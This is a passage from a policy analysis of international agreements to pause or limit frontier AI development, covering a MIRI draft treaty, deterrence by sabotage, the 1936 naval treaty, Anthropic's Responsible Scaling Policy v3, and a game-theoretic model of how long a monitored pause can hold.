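Under the MIRI draft treaty, member countries could own and buy AI chips under supervision, while sellers would normally have to refuse countries outside the treaty. The United States and China would lead the coalition through a council in which each has a veto. They would have to enforce the limits worldwide, because the researchers expect that if only the United States halted, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. If both countries halted, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

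Besides its limits on new training runs and on research, the draft would ban further training of existing models beyond 10^23 operations. Members would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites, and would have to update their lists every 90 days. If the council approved an inspection of a suspected site, the host country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. It would have to accept up to 20 such visits a year.

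The council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own site, much as the Soviet Union could have vetoed action on a complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention. A refusal would at least arouse suspicion, and both countries would keep investigating with their own intelligence services. But the draft's inspections would work better against smaller members than against the United States and China, which matter most.

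Countries outside the agreement would face increasing pressure if they tried to build a superintelligence. Members would normally begin with sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage the project or attack its facilities. It would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. The other members promise not to retaliate, but the country under attack would not have made that promise.

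The draft bases this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. This is a bold reading because the Charter refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one. A mistaken strike could also start the kind of war the treaty is meant to prevent. The researchers reply that force must remain available because some governments may wrongly think a superintelligence would benefit them. They point out that states already act this way without a treaty, so written limits might reduce abuse.

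They concede that no government is ready to sign such a treaty, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, as arms control agreements have often done. Countries would have little inducement to join until the United States and China agreed, because a country that the United States refused to supply could turn to China.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. They argue that a state that sees a rival approaching AI dominance would sabotage the rival's project to prevent it. If every major power expects this, none gains by rushing ahead. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

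The threat of attack could restrain an outsider that refuses every offer, but the government making the threat has to know when a project has become dangerous. That can be hard to tell, because a better training method, unlike a missile launch, may leave no trace outside the laboratory. The government may wait for certainty and act too late, or act on suspicion and attack a harmless project.

Defenders of using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent can argue that the largest data centres are easy to find, and that a developer may hold back because it cannot rule out an attack. This is fairly convincing for a huge new site in a desert, but less so for a country that spreads its chips over many buildings, which the threat would encourage it to do.

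The other danger is escalation. The best precedent is Iran, where the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly a joint American and Israeli operation, destroyed many uranium centrifuges in 2010. Iran went on enriching uranium, and Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Unlike Iran, China and the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and either might treat an attack on its leading laboratories as an act of war.

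Experts disagree about how likely states are to attack in this way. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and his co-authors at one extreme and Burdette and colleagues, who consider preventive war unlikely, at the other. Patell and Guest also quote a later essay in which Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". If so, reassurance is pointless. But deterrence also requires some trust, because a country will stop only if it believes that stopping will keep it safe.

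### Which measure suits which outsider

The measures differ mainly in what an outsider must need or fear for them to work:

| Outsider | Most promising measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies and their government | A joint limit with concessions and relief from chip controls | Beijing may expect to do without American chips soon |
| Third countries with AI ambitions | Chips and a vote in return for joining | They can turn to China unless it has joined |
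| Open-weight developers, before release | Conditions on chips and cloud services | The parties cannot stop one that has its own chips abroad |
| Smaller companies in the parties' countries | Domestic law, with help to pay for tests | The law may overlook a small company close to the frontier |
| Academic consortia | Conditions on public money and computers | Their published methods may still help others |
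| Known military and state laboratories | Matching limits with narrow inspections | Inspections may expose military secrets |
| Models already published | Limits on large-scale use, and better defences | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Secret state programmes | Chip tracking, intelligence and protection for whistleblowers | The parties must find the programme first |

Trade restrictions do not come first in any row of the table because they depend on the agreement already being large, but they could add pressure on third countries and on companies that sell abroad. Sabotage does not come first either because it is least credible against nuclear powers, which have the most advanced projects.

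None of these measures can undo the publication of a dangerous model. The MIRI researchers counted between 50 and 100 models trained above the draft's ceiling by mid-2025. Many of these have public weights, and the researchers accept that nobody can stop people from using them. The draft's limit on further training is meant to prevent large improvements, but 16 unsupervised chips could reach that limit in about six months, and removing a model's safeguards takes far less training.

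If a published model were dangerous just to run, the parties would have to supervise the use of chips as well as training. The researchers warn that this would be more invasive, and small-scale misuse would still go undetected. In practice, the parties would have to repair the weaknesses that the model could exploit, and persuade or compel developers not to publish another like it.

A secret state programme is harder still to deal with, because its government may have joined the agreement and accepted every inducement. Tracking chips from the factory makes such a programme more difficult to hide, but even if the parties could account for 99 per cent of ten million chips, the missing 100,000 could complete a training run the size of GPT-5's in 19 days.

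The researchers think intelligence services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure whether they can find one with 1,000. A site with 10,000 would now need about six months for such a run, and less time as training methods improve.

The draft therefore relies partly on people inside such programmes. It would forbid governments to punish whistleblowers, and it would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum. A scientist at a closed military site would still have to get a message out and trust a foreign government to protect them, as Pasechnik did when he left the Soviet Union. Until someone takes that risk or satellite images reveal the site, the parties may not know they have a reason to act.

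## Agreements that depend on what outsiders do

Parties to an agreement can decide in advance how they will respond to outsiders they cannot stop. Under conditional restraint, they hold back only while outsiders stay a stated distance behind, or only once enough others have joined.

The trigger is the event that changes what the parties must do, such as an outsider coming within three months of the frontier. The measurement is how they find out whether it has happened. The permitted response is what they may then do, from raising a limit slightly to developing at full speed. Amodei's condition that China must not overtake in the meantime includes a trigger, but no agreed way to measure China's progress and no stated response.

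Treaties often take effect only once enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol required ratification by at least eleven countries that together used two thirds of the chemicals it restricted. Under a similar rule in the ten-developer example, nobody would have to hold back until all ten had signed. A developer that refused would then get 0 instead of 9, so it would do better to sign. But the other nine would still gain by going ahead without it, so the rule works only if the holdout believes the others will not change it.

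### The 1936 naval treaty

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their battleships, and Japan accepted a smaller fleet than Britain or the United States. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, which ended the treaty two years later. At talks in London on a replacement, Japan demanded the same limit as Britain and the United States, failed to get it and walked out in January 1936. Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty that March. Japan did not sign, so it was an outsider to the new treaty rather than a defector from it.

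The new treaty, as reproduced in Papers Past's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936), limited each battleship to 35,000 tons. It also limited battleship guns to a calibre of 14 inches. Two provisions covered outsiders:

- The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the five Washington powers had not agreed to the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose.
- If an outsider built or ordered a ship beyond the treaty's limits, each party could exceed them as far as it thought its security required. It had to notify the others and consult them first. The parties used this clause to raise the size limit to 45,000 tons on 30 June 1938.

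The gun clause was easy to apply because everyone could see whether Japan had agreed by the deadline, and the treaty fixed the response in advance. The limit rose before the treaty took effect, since France ratified it only in June 1937 and Canada and Australia in July, according to UK Parliament's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936). The United States fitted 16-inch guns to its next battleships, but Britain had already ordered 14-inch guns for its own and kept them to avoid a delay.

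The size clause depended on what the parties could learn about Japanese shipyards. In February 1938 they asked Japan to confirm that it was not building larger ships. Japan declined, and they took its refusal as a reason to raise the limits. They still underestimated what Japan was building. It had begun the battleship *Yamato* the previous November, at about 64,000 tons and with 18-inch guns, far above even the raised limits.

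According to the text on Papers Past, the treaty let a party change its announced building programme if circumstances threatened its security, but another party's construction within the limits did not count as such a circumstance. An AI agreement would need the same rule, or Google could cite Anthropic's permitted training as a reason to exceed its own limit.

These clauses let the three powers raise their limits together instead of abandoning them. The clauses did not restrain Japan, and the higher limits restrained the parties less. The treaty was due to run until the end of 1942, but war broke out in September 1939. Battleships took years to build, so the parties had time to correct a mistake about what an outsider was doing, but AI developers might have only months to do so.

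### Anthropic's condition about its own lead

A single company can also make its restraint conditional. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, contains a duty to delay that depends on what competitors do. The previous version had committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did.

The duty applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress, and also has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

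The policy does not say how many months make a lead significant, and Anthropic measures its own lead. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear evidence of such a lead, but it can resume once it no longer believes it has one. Uncertainty about a rival's unreleased models therefore favours continuing development.

A second commitment applies only if every competitor with a highly capable model can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match their safety measures and delay until it does. If rivals are close behind and even one of them has not shown this, neither commitment requires a pause.

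Anthropic defends the change by arguing that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another argument, that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, since admitting it could force the company into very costly safeguards or a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that earlier versions already warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if others did not make similar ones. He accepts that the company had let people think it was more tightly bound. The realistic case for the new clause is that a company is more likely to keep a promise to pause when it has a long lead than a promise that could ruin it.

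The objection is that if every company adopted the clause, each could wait for the others. Suppose three companies with this policy are within two months of each other. None has a significant lead, so none has to pause, and they can race without breaking a promise. Each could also cite the others' weak safeguards as the reason the second commitment does not apply. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe, companies that draw level slow down together. Anthropic's lead clause is nearly the reverse, because the duty to delay ends when a rival draws level.

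In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the lead clause and says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. That may describe its intentions, but a competitor cannot rely on it when deciding whether to slow down. A promise to pause if named rivals did the same, with embedded evaluators to confirm it, would give those rivals a reason to pause too. As the subscribers' lawsuit shows, a court could also see such a promise as an agreement between competitors.

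### Gan's agreement game

A pause between two countries also depends on each being able to catch the other in time. Gan models this as a game in which a leader and a follower have both stopped capability research but continue safety research. The payoffs in the main example are the same for both countries:

- Each gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause.
- A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time.
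- Each gets 1.0 if both race.
- A country that keeps waiting while the other advances gets 0.6.

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. With monitoring, a country that catches the other cheating in time restarts its own programme, and both get a payoff of 1.0. A 32 per cent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating, because the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is the payoff from complying.

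"In time" means within the response window. If the follower cheats, the window is the time it needs to catch up with the halted leader, which is 12 months at the start of the pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later advances faster and the window shrinks. Monitoring must then uncover cheating sooner, which costs more.

Gan measures monitoring as the number of findings per month that the parties could expect if somebody were cheating. Each unit costs each country 27. The agreement can hold only if

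ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] / window ≤ monitoring ≤ (2.5 − 1.0) / 27

The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating. The right side is the most that either country will accept, since each gains only 1.5 more from cooperating than from racing. The two sides are equal when the window is 6.9 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Each country's payoff after paying for it |
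|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. According to Gan, cooperation can hold only until month 18.9. The gap between the two countries' AI models has not changed by then, so a government watching only that gap would see no warning.

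Two changes make the agreement last longer. If the follower commits to as much safety research as the leader, and the parties verify it, the pause becomes safer and more valuable to both. In the example, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 per cent and moves the date to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring moves the date to month 31.8. By that point, the planned 36-month pause would end before a secret programme could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start.

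The dates depend heavily on the assumptions. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, without evidence about what governments would accept. The main example also assumes that a country can respond as soon as it discovers cheating. A two-month delay brings the date forward to month 10.9. Gan assumes the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If that window shrinks too, the date could be month 12.4.

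The agreement also depends on how much the follower relies on copying. If the follower's own research is about a quarter as fast as the leader's, as the Institute for Progress's figures imply, cooperation can hold until roughly month 9. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, the agreement cannot start, given the assumed monitoring cost.

Gan also considers the much higher risks in the takeoff scenario, where a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At first, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation can then hold only until month 10.4.

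At the minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even when cooperation can hold, both countries may race because each expects the other to. The clock is therefore more useful for comparing agreements than for predicting how long one would last.

### A third developer in the game

Gan's game has only two countries, so the reasoning here is based on its formulas and is not a result from the paper. If a third developer raced outside the agreement with nobody monitoring it, a pause would give it more time to cause a disaster than a quick race would. The table shows how this extra danger would affect the two parties if everything else stayed the same.

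| Extra chance of catastrophe in a pause | Shortest workable window (months) | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| 2 percentage points | 7.9 | about 15 |
| 5 percentage points | 9.8 | about 8 |
| 10 percentage points | 13.6 | cannot start |

The outsider makes cooperation less valuable, so the parties will pay for less monitoring just when cheating has become more tempting. These effects depend on how much more danger the outsider adds to a pause than to a race. If it posed a separate 10 per cent chance of catastrophe whatever the parties did, cheating would lose value too, and cooperation could hold until about month 21.

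The outsider might also reach the frozen frontier. The hypothetical third country considered earlier, whose research is a quarter as fast as the follower's, would need about 34 months, and the parties' own agreement would probably have failed by then. An outsider as capable as Gan's follower would need only 12 months, and the parties would have to restart before then, however well they monitored each other. They might also mistake the outsider's work for a partner's secret programme, which cannot happen in the game because every finding there is true.

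### Plan A and the five-year pause

The AI Futures Project, headed by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released a much longer plan in July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The project's *AI 2040* presents "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In Gan's timetable, the two governments agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each government declares its computing power, inspectors count chips, and training takes place only in audited clusters. The plan also calls for "total research transparency", under which frontier companies publish their algorithms, training methods and alignment techniques.

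Five years is far longer than any of the periods in Gan's example. Continuing the follower equation into the fifth year gives a response window of little more than a month. For cooperation to hold until then, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of what Gan assumes. A one-month delay in responding would use up nearly the whole window. On these assumptions, the pause would fail well before 2040.

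However, Plan A differs from the example in ways that could help. The governments would have six years before the pause to make inspections cheaper and more reliable. The plan also tries to make progress reversible, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. If the deal collapsed, the chips added since it began would be destroyed. Each government might hold a switch that disables the other's new chips. Alternatively, the United States might build data centres in Mongolia and China might build them in Canada, where the other government could destroy them with less risk of war.

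This would slow Gan's clock, which advances only because computing power grows. A country that cheated and lost all its new chips would return to roughly the 12-month window. But the switches work only on chips that the other side knows about, and a secret programme would use others. Mongolia and Canada would also have to be reliable parties to the agreement, since an outsider that hosted the chips might seize them.

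Other parts of the plan could shorten the time available to respond. The plan would let companies in several countries reach similar capability levels, and Gan finds that closer rivals have less time to respond. Published methods would help inspectors and safety researchers, but also anyone running a secret project. *A short summary of AI 2040* accepts that the pause cannot stop every covert project and that the danger grows the longer the pause lasts. Limiting the production of new chips would address this danger more directly than better detection would.

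### Withdrawal terms

A party may want to leave because an outsider is catching up, even if every other party has kept its word. The United States gave a similar reason for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Russia in 2002. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty hindered defence against "terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks", which would come from actors outside the treaty.

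*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* distinguishes withdrawal from relaxation, in which the limits rise for everyone because the danger has fallen. None of the treaties it surveys sets specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. For AI, it recommends a five-year agreement during which a new organisation proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

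A party could also withdraw over "extraordinary events" with four months' notice. The paper bases this period on a scenario in which an outsider acquires enough chips to match the leading parties and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so the parties could restart before the outsider was ready. The paper proposes omitting the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically reach the frontier.

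A four-month notice period is sensible for an outsider whose construction site the parties can see, but too long for a party that has been cheating in secret. If Gan's countries had to wait four months before responding to a breach, cooperation could hold only until about month 4. An agreement should therefore let the parties respond to a verified breach immediately and apply the notice period only to outsiders.

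The agreement should also define the extraordinary events that would allow a party to withdraw. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, citing hostile American policy, and governments still disagree about whether it legally left. A clause like the one for the 1936 gun limit would be clearer, and would let the parties raise a training limit by a fixed amount without leaving the agreement.

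### A twelve-month pause with a seven-month lead

Suppose the parties' best model is seven months ahead of the best model any outsider has released. The parties want to pause for twelve months, but they cannot measure outsiders' unreleased models. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese developers tend to release models quickly, but a pause would give them a reason to delay releases.

The table uses Gan's follower equation to estimate how many months an outsider would need to reach the frozen frontier. It compares Gan's follower with one that has a sixteenth of the leader's computing power and therefore does more of its own research.

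| Outsider's unreleased progress at the start | Gan's follower | Follower with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| 2 months | 11.2 | 8.7 |
| 4 months | 9.0 | 6.6 |

The twelve-month pause preserves the lead in only one of the six cases, and the parties cannot tell which case they are in.

A trigger like Anthropic's would never start the pause, because it requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, and the parties cannot get that evidence without seeing unreleased models.

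Suppose instead that the parties pause at once and agree to resume when an outsider releases a model less than three months behind theirs. If Gan's follower releases everything it builds, it reaches that point after about five months. The parties would then resume too early, because the follower would need nearly eight more months to catch up, as it has less and less to copy.

If the outsider releases nothing, the same trigger fails in the opposite and more dangerous way. The parties' models are frozen and the outsider's public record doesn't change, so the measured lead stays at seven months. The outsider could pass the parties in the ninth month while every published comparison still showed the parties seven months ahead.

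A safer agreement would last six months and continue only if outsiders admitted auditors, or if evidence about their chips showed that they could not catch up in time. Six months is short enough for every case in the table, though the last case leaves less than three weeks to restart. The parties would treat an outsider's silence as a reason to resume, much as the naval powers did with Japan in 1938. This rule could end a useful pause because of an outsider with nothing to hide, but that outsider could prolong the pause by admitting auditors.
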